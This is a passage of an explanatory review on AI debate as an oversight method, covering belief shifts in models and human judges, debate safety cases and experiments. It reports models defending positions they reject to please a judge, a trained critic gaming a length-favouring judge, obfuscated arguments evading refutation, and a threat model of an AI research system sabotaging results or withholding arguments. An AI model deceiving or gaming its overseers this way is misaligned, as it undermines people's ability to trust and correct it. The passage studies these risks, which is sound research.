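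The score has a bias like the one Chen and Risen found in free-choice experiments. A model that answers 40 half the time and 60 half the time, whatever anyone tells it, would score +10 on average. Whether its first answer is 40 or 60, its second averages 50, so it appears to have moved 10 points away from its original view even though arguing had no effect on it.

Random variation could also inflate the share of changed answers, especially as the researchers wrote the dilemmas to have no obvious solution and kept those on which models disagreed. Researchers could correct for this by asking each question twice with no debate in between and subtracting the change. The published comparisons are instead between debate and other ways of influencing a model. In one of these, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers to a set of political questions after researching a book on the web, which suggests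 that random variation can be small. But those questions covered familiar topics such as gun control, on which GPT-5 probably answers more consistently than on an invented dilemma.

### Whose arguments changed the answer

Geng and colleagues asked for the model's final answer at the end of the debate, when the conversation contained its own arguments, its opponent's arguments and its replies to them. Their design therefore can't separate the effects of the model's own arguments from those of its opponent's. The changes went towards the opponent's answer, so the model's own arguments didn't prevent them, though they may have made the changes smaller.

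In a second experiment, one model tried to change the other's mind with a particular technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. GPT-5 changed its answer between 61% and 73% of the time, depending on the technique, compared with 55% in the debates. Defending its own view in the debates may have made it slightly less likely to change its answer. But DeepSeek changed its answer slightly more often in the debates than under any of the techniques, and the other two models showed no clear pattern. The instructions also differed, since debaters could use any arguments they liked.

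The researchers also had models read long political texts, which shifted their answers towards the politics of the text. They then blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. On a small set of topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts and between 83% and 90% after reading the cut versions. The general slant of a text may therefore matter more than its specific points. If the same is true of essays and debates, biased argument search is a poor explanation of the shifts in models, because it depends on the reasons a person finds. But the evidence is thin, because blanking out sentences by similarity can easily leave relevant arguments behind, and DeepSeek hardly shifted even after reading the full texts.

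Experimenters could edit the transcript to separate the effect of the model's own arguments from that of its opponent's. After a debate, they could ask the model the question again, once with only its own turns in the transcript and once with only its opponent's. They could also swap the labels, so that the model's own arguments appear to come from the opponent. If swapping only the labels changes the answer, the answer depends partly on who appears to have made each argument.

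Researchers can also study these shifts by tracking debaters' confidence. Suppose two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and after each round researchers privately ask each copy how likely it is to win. The two estimates should add up to 100%. If both estimates are 70%, at least one copy is overconfident, and researchers can tell this without knowing the correct answer. Both copies have read the same arguments, so if both become more confident as the debate goes on, the quality of the arguments can't justify it. The cause must be something that differs between them, such as the side they were given or which turns are labelled as their own.

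A debater can expect to win without believing its answer, though, just as a lawyer can expect to win a bad case. Schwardmann and colleagues avoided a similar problem by asking human debaters about debates in other rooms. Researchers could ask a model how two other debaters would do on the same question.

### A new conversation with the same model

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Write θ for the parameters, x for a question, c for the text already in the conversation and y for an answer. The chance of each answer is then

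$$P_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

When GPT-4o writes an essay or GPT-5 takes part in a debate, the context c gets longer but the weights θ stay the same, so any change in the model's answers comes from the context. In a new conversation c is empty again, so the model is as likely to give each answer as it was before.

The Putin study relied on conversations not affecting one another. Lehr and colleagues ran the different conditions in sets, on the same day and from the same account, but with the memory feature off. A pro-Putin essay in one conversation therefore could not raise the ratings in the next and distort the comparison between conditions.

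In people, by contrast, the shift can last for days. The tournament debaters still leaned towards their assigned sides on the second day, and participants in the Swedish experiments still showed part of the shift a week later. The experiments on models included no comparable follow-up. Geng and colleagues measured answers straight after each task and say that nobody yet knows how long the shifts last, even within one conversation. The shifts might fade as unrelated text builds up, or later text might reinforce them.

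Asking the question again in a new conversation is still useful, because the answer can reveal influences that researchers have overlooked. For example, a memory feature can carry a note about an old debate into a new conversation, and a company can update its model between sessions. Both problems complicated the Putin pilots. Asking in a new conversation before the debate also gives a cleaner record of a model's prior belief than asking halfway through, when the transcript has already begun to affect its answers.

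Shifts within one conversation can still have consequences. When a system argues for an answer and then keeps working in the same conversation, its arguments remain in its context. The behaviour results suggest that these arguments can influence what it does as well as what it says.

Training on debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed, does change the model's parameters, θ. A model that often wins with answers it would not otherwise give might start to give them outside debates too, or it might only become better at arguing. Neither study trained a model, so neither tested this. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same questions before and after training, in new conversations that contain no debate. They would also need a comparison model trained for just as long without defending assigned answers, because any further training can change what a model says.

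## AI debaters who defend answers they do not believe

In 2018, Irving and colleagues based the case for AI debate on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, a debater does best by telling the truth, because its opponent will expose any lie, and the judge can rely on the winner without knowing the subject. Michael and colleagues note that the original rules also tell judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie, so a debater that plays perfectly should never lie.

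A lie may be a false statement or a statement the speaker doesn't believe, so the assumption can be read in two ways. On the refutation reading, a good opponent can find the flaws in a false answer, whether or not the debater defending it believes it. On the sincerity reading, debaters argue better for what they believe. If so, Carro and colleagues point out, a debater sincerely convinced of a wrong answer could argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the right one, and debate would fail where the AI system is mistaken.

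| | Debater believes its answer | Debater does not believe its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | Advantage on both readings | Advantage only on the refutation reading |
| Answer is wrong | Advantage only on the sincerity reading | No advantage on either reading |

A capable model usually believes the correct answer, so in most debates the debater defending the correct answer also believes it, while its opponent defends a wrong answer it does not believe. The same debater should therefore win whether the advantage comes from the answer being correct or from the debater believing it. Only debates in which the model believes a wrong answer can distinguish between these two explanations.

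There is slight evidence from human debaters for the sincerity reading. At the debating tournaments, adjudicators gave marginally higher scores to debaters whose beliefs already matched the side they drew.

### How an opponent exposes a false answer

Irving and colleagues illustrate refutation with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must split her total under the rules, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob says the second figure is wrong. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again disputes the second figure. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. A count up to 2ⁿ takes n splits, so a count up to about a million takes 20.

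Alice loses whether she is lying or has miscounted, but only if Bob knows which half is wrong. If he also thinks that 15 is prime, he can't point to the error, however much he wants to win. So on the refutation reading, belief still matters because the opponent has to know what is wrong, not because anyone has to be sincere. This is a problem if the debaters are copies of one model, since copies tend to share their mistakes.

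An obfuscated argument is a long argument containing an error that would take either debater far too much computing to find. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can only guess where the error is, so a dishonest debater can escape refutation.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the debaters had no beliefs at all. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two players saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a false one, and they took turns showing the judge a pixel until it had seen six. A search program played both sides, trying thousands of pixel sequences and checking how the judge would respond. It tried all nine false digits for each image, and the player naming the false digit won if the judge chose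 any of them.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment in which two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that couldn't see the whole image. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the judge saw six pixels and 85.2% when it saw four. Without the debate, the judge identified only 48.2% of digits from four pixels. The program playing both sides had no opinion about the image, so sincerity can't explain the honest player's advantage. That player won more often because a real 4 has more pixels that look like part of a 4.

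The liar did much better when it didn't have to name a digit in advance. The honest player then won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The honest player's advantage therefore depended partly on making the liar commit to one answer. The players also couldn't lie about the pixels, whereas debaters who use words can lie about the evidence.

### Questions on which the models had settled answers

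Carro and colleagues tested the sincerity reading on language models. Their debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 250 moral scenarios and 50 contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, a scientist learns that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. The models had to take a clear position in at most 50 words.

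The researchers kept only the 145 questions on which none of the four models changed sides after a rewording. If the models had been equally likely to change sides, and had done so independently, each would have changed sides on about 17% of the original questions.

The researchers also asked each question six times and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

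Here $p_i$ is the share of replies that gave answer i, and a refusal counts as a third possible answer. H is 0 if all six replies agree and 0.45 if one differs. The models' averages ranged from 0.011 to 0.021, which means each model gave mixed replies to only three to five of the 145 questions.

These answers were very stable, but the selection also favored questions with an obvious moral answer. In one scenario, a judge can take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. In another, a personal trainer can claim certificates they don't have. The models followed the moral rule in both. A debater who has to defend taking the bribe is arguing against its prior belief and also has a weak case.

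### Choosing the side the judge will like

Before some debates, one model chose which side to defend. The researchers told it that the goal was to convince the judge, and described a judge they had designed to disagree with it. For example, if the model had put duty before retribution, they might describe the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

When the models were given a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own answer and chose the side that judge would prefer. They rarely did so without the description. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

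Switching sides doesn't show that a model's belief changed. It was told to win, and defending what the judge already thinks is a sensible way to do that. But switching does mean that researchers can't assume a debater believes the side it chooses. Irving and colleagues had hoped that debate would be safer because "no one is forced to lie". A debater that is free to choose may still defend a position it rejects if it expects the judge to favor that position.

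The vindictive judge was invented, however. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, decided the debates, with instructions to be objective and no assigned personality. Debaters who had chosen a side to suit the invented judge could also see that judge's description while they argued, so some of them may have tailored their arguments to the invented judge instead of the real one.

### The advantage of speaking second

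Every model debated every other model on all 145 questions. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and could not concede. In simultaneous debates, neither side saw the other's argument until the round ended. In sequential debates, the second speaker could answer the first within the round and had the last word.

The second speaker usually won. Each pair of models had 290 sequential debates, so an unbiased judge would have given the second speaker about 145 wins, and 163 or more would have been statistically significant. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more often than expected by chance. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

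Carro and colleagues attribute this to bias in the judge and say that the design rules out an effect of the assigned sides, because each model opened one of the two debates on every question. But the first speaker chose its own side and, to please the invented judge, often chose one it didn't believe. The second speaker then had to defend the answer the first speaker believed. If the models mostly agreed, the second speaker often believed that answer too. Having each model open once doesn't correct for this, because the same thing happens in both debates.

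In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. They assigned sides to the debaters at random, so the speaking order did not depend on what a model believed. But they measured how often the judge was right rather than who won, so the two results could both be true. Irving and colleagues had found that their honest player did slightly better when it went second (90.4% compared with 87.4%), and had suggested simultaneous turns as one remedy.

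### More wins for the believed answer

The researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess, to measure how persuasive each model was. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

| | Simultaneous debates | Sequential debates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
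| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

In simultaneous debates, the formula gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it actually won 80% of the time.

The researchers then rated each model as two separate debaters, one defending its prior beliefs and one opposing them. All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed, though the size of the gap varied. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly as persuasive as o3 when each defended its own beliefs, but Claude's rating fell much more than o3's when they argued against those beliefs. So o3's lead over Claude came largely from being better at arguing for answers it did not believe.

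Carro and colleagues say that this supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they found the same advantage in consultancy, where no one refutes the model's argument, so something other than refutation must explain at least part of it. They also tested whether the models differed in persuasiveness, but report no such test for the gap between believed and rejected answers.

### Sincerity, a stronger case or a judge who agrees

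If all four models would refuse the bribe, the debater who defends refusing is always the one who believes its side. If that debater wins, the results can't show whether it won because it was sincere, because the case for refusing is better, or because Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse too.

The side a debater defended seems to have strongly affected Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts. In simultaneous debates, it judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and in different orders. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favored the same answer, compared with about 58% expected from coin tosses. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, although a question with one much stronger side would produce the same consistency.

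Suppose that sincerity has no effect at all, and that the side Haiku usually picks is the side the debaters believe on nine questions out of ten. The believed side would then win

$$0.9 \times 0.845 + 0.1 \times 0.155 \approx 0.78$$

of the debates. The nine in ten is invented, but it shows that the believed side could win easily without any help from sincerity.

To keep the debates fair, the researchers had each model argue both sides against every opponent, swapped the order in which Haiku read the arguments, and gave Haiku no personality. These precautions make it fair to compare o3 with GPT-4o, but they don't separate the effect of sincerity from the effect of having the stronger side, because a model that argues both sides of the bribery question still has the stronger case only when it defends what it believes.

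Questions on which the models disagree could separate them. Suppose model A believes answer X, model B believes answer Y, and both argue each side against the same third model. Write $w_{A,X}$ for the share of debates that A wins when it defends X, and so on. If skill, the strength of the side and sincerity simply add up, the effect of sincerity is

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(w_{A,X} - w_{B,X}) - (w_{A,Y} - w_{B,Y})\bigr]$$

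For example, A might win 70% of its debates for X and 40% for Y, while B wins 60% for X and 50% for Y. A is then 10 points better than B at defending X, which A believes, and 10 points worse at defending Y, which B believes, so sincerity adds 10 points to a model's win rate. The strength of each side cancels out because both models defend it. Any general difference in skill and the judge's own view also cancel out.

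Carro and colleagues had every model debate every other model, and their data are public, so others could attempt this calculation. It would work only if the four models disagreed on enough of the 145 questions. The printed examples suggest that they mostly agreed. For instance, all the models put obeying the law before keeping a promise whenever the two conflicted.

### Better arguments for the losing side

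In a separate test, GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that a model had written for and against its own belief on the same question. GPT-5 was not told which argument matched the model's belief. It judged the arguments against the belief to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also judged them slightly more aggressive, picking them as the less attacking of the two 46.4% of the time (p = 0.0027).

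Carro and colleagues call it a paradox that the better arguments lost more often. They suggest that lying takes people more mental effort and leads to longer, more elaborate stories, which may look like better arguments, but they doubt that this applies to models.

A simpler explanation is that the two judges had different tasks. GPT-5 rated single arguments, while Haiku judged both which side was more convincing and which position was right. Haiku could easily judge the case for taking a bribe to be well written and still conclude that taking it is wrong. A debater with the weaker case may also need to give more examples and attack its opponent more.

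GPT-5 preferred the arguments for answers the debaters did not believe, which counts against the idea that models argue better for what they believe. This makes it more likely that the believed answers won because they were easier to defend or because Haiku already agreed with them. However, GPT-5's preferences may not reflect whatever made the sincere arguments persuasive in a full debate.

None of this shows whether debate led the judge to the truth, because these questions have no agreed answers. A judge that favours what debaters believe is useful only if those beliefs are usually correct.

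### When the model believes the wrong answer

In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, which used questions with known answers, every debater they rated was more persuasive when defending the correct answer. That fits the refutation reading, but the models usually also believed the correct answer. When asked directly, Gemini Pro 1.5 correctly answered 88% of the questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, 84% of the questions with no such text, and 71% of those with images.

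Their "open debate", in which one debater defends the model's own answer, gives a better test. They reused debates with randomly assigned sides and looked up which debater had happened to get the model's own answer, so neither debater had any sense of having chosen its side. When the model's own answer is wrong, the opponent is defending a correct answer that the model rejects. On the sincerity reading, the opponent should do badly, while on the refutation reading, it can still point out what is wrong with the model's answer.

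In open consultancy, where the model defends its own answer unopposed, the judge was about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less likely to accept a right answer and much less likely to accept a wrong one. If the opponent had only made the judge more doubtful, both acceptance rates should have fallen by about the same amount. So a debater can help expose a mistake even when it would make the same mistake itself.

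This supports the refutation reading, but not conclusively. The judge may have known some of the answers and relied more on its own knowledge after hearing two sides. The judge was still less accurate when the model's own answer was wrong than when it was right, possibly because the opponent argued insincerely, or because questions that fool a strong model tend to fool a weaker judge too.

Open debate doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate overall. If the model is right 84% of the time, each percentage point of accuracy the judge loses on the questions the model gets right has to be offset by a gain of about 5 points (0.84/0.16) on the rest. Open debate may still be worth that loss in training, because a judge that accepts wrong answers trains the model to keep giving them.

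*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* goes further and lets the critic decide whether to agree with the answer. This avoids "forced false advocacy", the paper's term for making a debater argue for something it thinks is false. Adding such a critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models, and in those three the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, they were about equally good at this and the critic made no difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that the critic's ability to detect wrong answers matters more than whether it has to take the other side.

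In the same experiments, further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. A single independent criticism produced nearly all of the benefit, at least when researchers used debate without training on it. If that holds more widely, designers could get most of the benefit without making a model argue at length for an answer it rejects.

### Training on both sides

The models in these experiments had already been trained in ways that encourage honesty. Kenton and colleagues note that this may have handicapped the debaters who had to defend wrong answers. Training models to win debates could remove that handicap, along with any advantage today's debaters get from sincerity, because it rewards them for defending any answer well.

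*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, describes an early attempt at such training. The model debated copies of itself about short stories, and each debater had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The model then learned from a judge's preferences between arguments. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, this training raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

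A human debater who defends one side of a motion drifts towards believing it. A model trained by debating copies of itself defends both sides equally often, so any drift in its beliefs caused only by arguing should roughly cancel out.

The rewards for defending each side don't cancel out if the judge picks one side more often. Suppose the judge picks the correct answer in 70% of the debates on a question. Then 70% of the winning arguments are for the correct answer, and training on them may push the model towards believing it. If the judge is usually wrong, training may push the model towards the wrong answer. So if training on assigned sides changes beliefs, the judge's opinion probably determines the direction. Training might also leave the model's beliefs unchanged, because every debate prompt names a side to defend and an ordinary question does not. Or it might make the model less sure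 of its answers, since it has learned to make a good case for either side.

No study discussed here has measured this drift. The 2024 tests by Kenton's and Arnesen's teams focus on the judge's accuracy, and Carro and colleagues measured beliefs but didn't train their models.

The closest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, in which one model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. Half of its training rewarded it for convincing a judge that solutions were wrong, whether or not they were, but its accuracy as a solver still rose from slightly below 67% to 74.7%. Accuracy reached 72.6% when the model was trained without a critic and 77.3% when it was trained on the true answers, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two results.

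That is reassuring but limited. The critic attacked solutions and never had to defend a particular wrong answer. The researchers measured whether the model solved new problems correctly, not whether it changed its mind about questions it had argued over. Mathematics may also be unusually safe because the model can check its own work, whereas it has no comparable check to keep its answer to a moral question from shifting.

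In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. The solver was right most of the time, so the critic must have been winning against many correct solutions. The judge favored longer criticisms, so the critic could easily persuade it that a correct solution was wrong. Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed this, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors.

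Irving and colleagues warned that two debaters might both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. Assigning sides at random would keep them in practice, because one debater would always be defending the wrong answer. This is a reason to have models argue against their beliefs during training, even if other designs give the judge better information.

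### A safety case that does not depend on sincerity

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four steps:

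1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Its error rate stays low during use, because the company keeps training it through debate.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause a disaster in this setting.

They define honesty as giving correct answers, whether or not the debater believes them, so even a sincere mistake counts as dishonest. Their argument therefore relies on the refutation reading. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, which would rule out most of Carro and colleagues' questions.

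A drift in beliefs would matter to this argument if it produced more wrong answers. As an invented example, suppose that sabotage takes at least 20 bad actions out of 1,000 and that errors are independent. With an error rate of 0.5%, the chance of 20 or more errors is less than one in a million. If the error rate drifts to 2%, the chance rises to a little over one half. If the drift affects a whole class of questions, the errors won't be independent, and even a low average rate could be dangerous.

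Continued training should correct such a drift if the judge can recognise the wrong answers. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the system, training will reward those answers. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that human judges don't make systematic mistakes, and they expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. They also need to rule out that a system withholds winning arguments to keep training from reinforcing them, and nobody yet knows how to do this. They say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

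The second step also depends on solving the problem of obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues hope to solve it with prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability of each. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a simpler format that covers the same range of problems and has a stronger mathematical guarantee. Both formats work only for problems where small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. The proofs are about which strategies win, so they apply whether or not the debaters believe what they say.

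A debater that says only true things can still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, the debaters can choose and frame true evidence in ways that influence what the judge concludes about other matters. Buhl and colleagues concede that their checks might miss research papers whose claims are true but subtly misleading.

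## Judges who already hold a view when they hear an AI debate

Two people can hear the same debate, reason equally well and still reach opposite verdicts because they started with different views. Before researchers call a judge stubborn, they need to work out how much the debate should have changed that judge's view.

### How far a debate should move a judge

The arithmetic of belief updating is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. After a debate, the new odds should be

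$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid F)}$$

where T means that the claim is true, F that it is false, and E is what the judge heard. The last fraction is how many times likelier the judge was to hear this if the claim is true. If it is 4, a judge who started at 20% ends with odds of 4 to 4, or 50%. Judges who start elsewhere should end elsewhere:

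| Chance before the debate | Chance after it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% |

All four judges have responded correctly. The one who started at 5% still thinks the claim is probably false and would pick the same answer as before. This isn't bias, because moving this judge to 50% would take evidence that is 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A judge who jumped from 20% to 90% on the evidence these four heard would have overreacted, even if the claim turned out to be true.

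The last fraction is the hardest to estimate. A fluent case is weak evidence if a skilled debater could have made one for either side. Suppose a debater makes a convincing case 90% of the time when its answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Hearing a convincing case should then raise the judge's confidence in the answer from 20% to only 22%. Evidence that is harder to fake should move the judge more. If a quotation supporting a claim turns up in 60% of debates when the claim is true and 15% when it is false, it is four times as likely to appear when the claim is true, and finding one should raise the judge's confidence in the claim from 20% to 50%.

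People who rate evidence against their view as weaker may therefore be reasoning well, as in the death penalty example. Calibration is a better test of a judge than whether they discount opposing evidence. If a judge is calibrated, about 20% of the claims they give a 20% chance are true. Judges fail this test if they cling to mistaken views or believe every persuasive speech.

### Stories the judge had not read

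The first experiments on human judges mostly avoided prior beliefs. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for a correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help judges who had not read the whole text choose between the answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them.

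In Michael and colleagues' longer, interactive debates, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with human debaters, compared with 74% after consultancy (p = 0.04). Debate had no such advantage with GPT-4, where judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. Judges rated GPT-4 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters.

Debate between models did help human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where the debaters could again see a text that the judges could not. Judges were more accurate and better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. The advantage remained when the researchers counted only verdicts above a confidence threshold, whatever threshold they chose.

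The length of the debates may explain why the early results were worse, but the experiments also differed in their debaters and in what judges could do. All of them used questions about texts the judge hadn't fully read. Such a judge has little reason to hold a firm view and good reason to want information from the debaters, unlike someone who has spent two years arguing with relatives about vaccines.

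### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose claims about COVID-19 and climate change because people hold strong views on them. For the COVID-19 experiment, they recruited English speakers in the United States with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about the origin of the virus, how well vaccines work and whether masks work.

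Each judge assessed several factual claims. Judges interacted with either two opposing AI advisers or a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer in some sessions. GPT-4o played all the advisers and received no information about the judge's opinions.

After debate, judges assessed 70.1% of the COVID-19 claims correctly. Across the two topics, their accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. On COVID-19, the advantage was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics.

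The 4.7-point gap in the second pair of numbers is between judges who heard a debate and judges who heard a consultant, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. It doesn't measure how far any sceptic moved during a debate, though the abstract can give that impression by saying that debate helps sceptics who start out wrong "move toward accurate views".

Debate had a larger advantage for mainstream judges because they did worse than sceptics with a consultant, while the two groups were about equally accurate after a debate. If both groups scored about 70% after debate, mainstream judges were right about 55% of the time with a consultant and sceptics about 65%. This is surprising because the mainstream judges started with beliefs closer to the scientific consensus. Rahman and colleagues think debate helped them by exposing them to competing evidence. Mainstream judges may also have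 been more willing to trust an adviser who sounded like an expert, even when the adviser was wrong, while sceptics may have distrusted everyone.

The difference between mainstream judges and sceptics may be due to chance, though. In the statistical model for consultancy, a mainstream judge's odds of being right were 0.70 times a sceptic's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.10. The test of whether debate helped one group more than the other gave p = 0.13. The safest conclusion is that debate worked better than consultancy overall for judges who cared about the subject, but nobody yet knows which group it helped more.

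Two models classified the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Their classifications agreed that debaters used conflicting evidence on 67% of claims, while consultants used it on 43% to 56%. Both debaters and consultants rarely appealed to empathy, told personal stories or tried to build rapport. A judge who shifts their view after seeing conflicting evidence may be doing so for the right kind of reason, although a debater can also select evidence misleadingly.

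### Switching to the right answer, and away from it

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, shows in more detail who changed their minds. The researchers used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each judge first said which of two general statements was true, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For aircraft, one specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only funded research and gave up.

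Each judge then read one debate about the specific statements, or questioned one consultant, and answered again. The table divides the judges by their general belief:

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 | 66 |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 | 70 |
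| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 58 | 73 |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57 | 74 |

Judges who started with a false general belief gained most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Confusion alone could have caused this rise, since people who give up and guess are right half the time. But confusion should also have pulled the other group's accuracy down towards 50%, and that group improved. Its improvement was small, with six judges switching to the right answer and two switching away from it. Neither group's gain is statistically significant by itself.

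Across the groups combined, 38 of the 92 debate judges were right at first and 54 were wrong. Only 4 of the 38 abandoned the right answer (11%), while 19 of the 54 abandoned the wrong one (35%). Accuracy rose by 16 points. If judges had switched at the overall rate of one in four regardless of who was right, it would have risen by about 4 points, just because more judges started out wrong.

With a consultant, 18 of the 41 judges who were initially right abandoned the right answer (44%), and 16 of the 39 who were initially wrong abandoned the wrong one (41%). Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but at about the same rate in both directions. It also raised judges' confidence more, by 16 points compared with 10 for debate, even though their answers were no better than before.

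The evidence from comparing the two formats is weaker than the evidence from comparisons within each. The debate group started 10 points lower than the consultancy group and finished about 9 points higher, a lead that could easily be chance with so few people. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts check them. One of their "true" general statements is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a careful judge might reject if it means transplantable organs.

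The judges' views were also weak, with an average confidence of only 58 out of 100 before the debate. They had probably never argued with anyone about mirror molecules. Carro and colleagues chose such subjects because supervisors of advanced AI will often have to judge matters outside their expertise. Their result complements the COVID-19 experiment, which tested stronger beliefs but does not give as simple a count of switches in each direction.

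Less confident judges gained about 4 points more from the debate than confident ones, though this too could be chance. Reasonable judges would show the same pattern. In the table of updates at the start, the evidence that moves one judge from 20% to 50% doesn't change the answer of a judge who starts at 5%.

### Does answering first commit the judge?

Asking judges for an answer before the debate might make them defend it, as the free-choice experiments and Eyster and colleagues' theory of rationalisation suggest. If so, some of the resistance to changing their minds that seems to come from judges' prior beliefs would come from having asked them to answer first.

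Carro and colleagues asked every judge for a first answer, so their experiment can't measure this effect. It does show that judges who have given a first answer often change it. A quarter of the debate judges did, as did more than 40% of the judges who had a consultant.

One part of their design comes closer to a test. Another 89 judges gave a first answer and read a debate, but then answered a different question on the same general subject. A judge who had just read about the ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges had no earlier answer to the second question to defend, and they were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the judges who answered the same question twice.

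If giving a first answer made judges stick to it, they should have done better on the new question, which they had not yet answered. But the new question was also harder, because the debate had not covered it directly, and the two effects might have cancelled out. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so it does not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Every judge had also already taken a position on the general subject, and might have wanted to defend it when answering any question about that subject.

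A direct test would ask a random half of the judges for an answer before the debate and the other half only afterwards, then compare their final accuracy. The experiment would need many more people than these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference when judges are right about 60% of the time, researchers would need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.10^2} \approx 376$$

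judges in each half. A 5-point difference would take about 1,500.

Until somebody runs it, designers face a trade-off. They can have a separate group answer without a debate, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2024, which shows how well people do unaided and leaves the debate judges uncommitted. But this baseline can't show which judges switched, and the counts of switches were the most informative part of the 2026 experiment.

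Asking judges for a probability, as Michael and colleagues did, may be a reasonable compromise. A judge who has written 60% can move to 45% without admitting to a mistake, and loses points under the study's scoring rule by refusing to move.

### Models that play believers and sceptics

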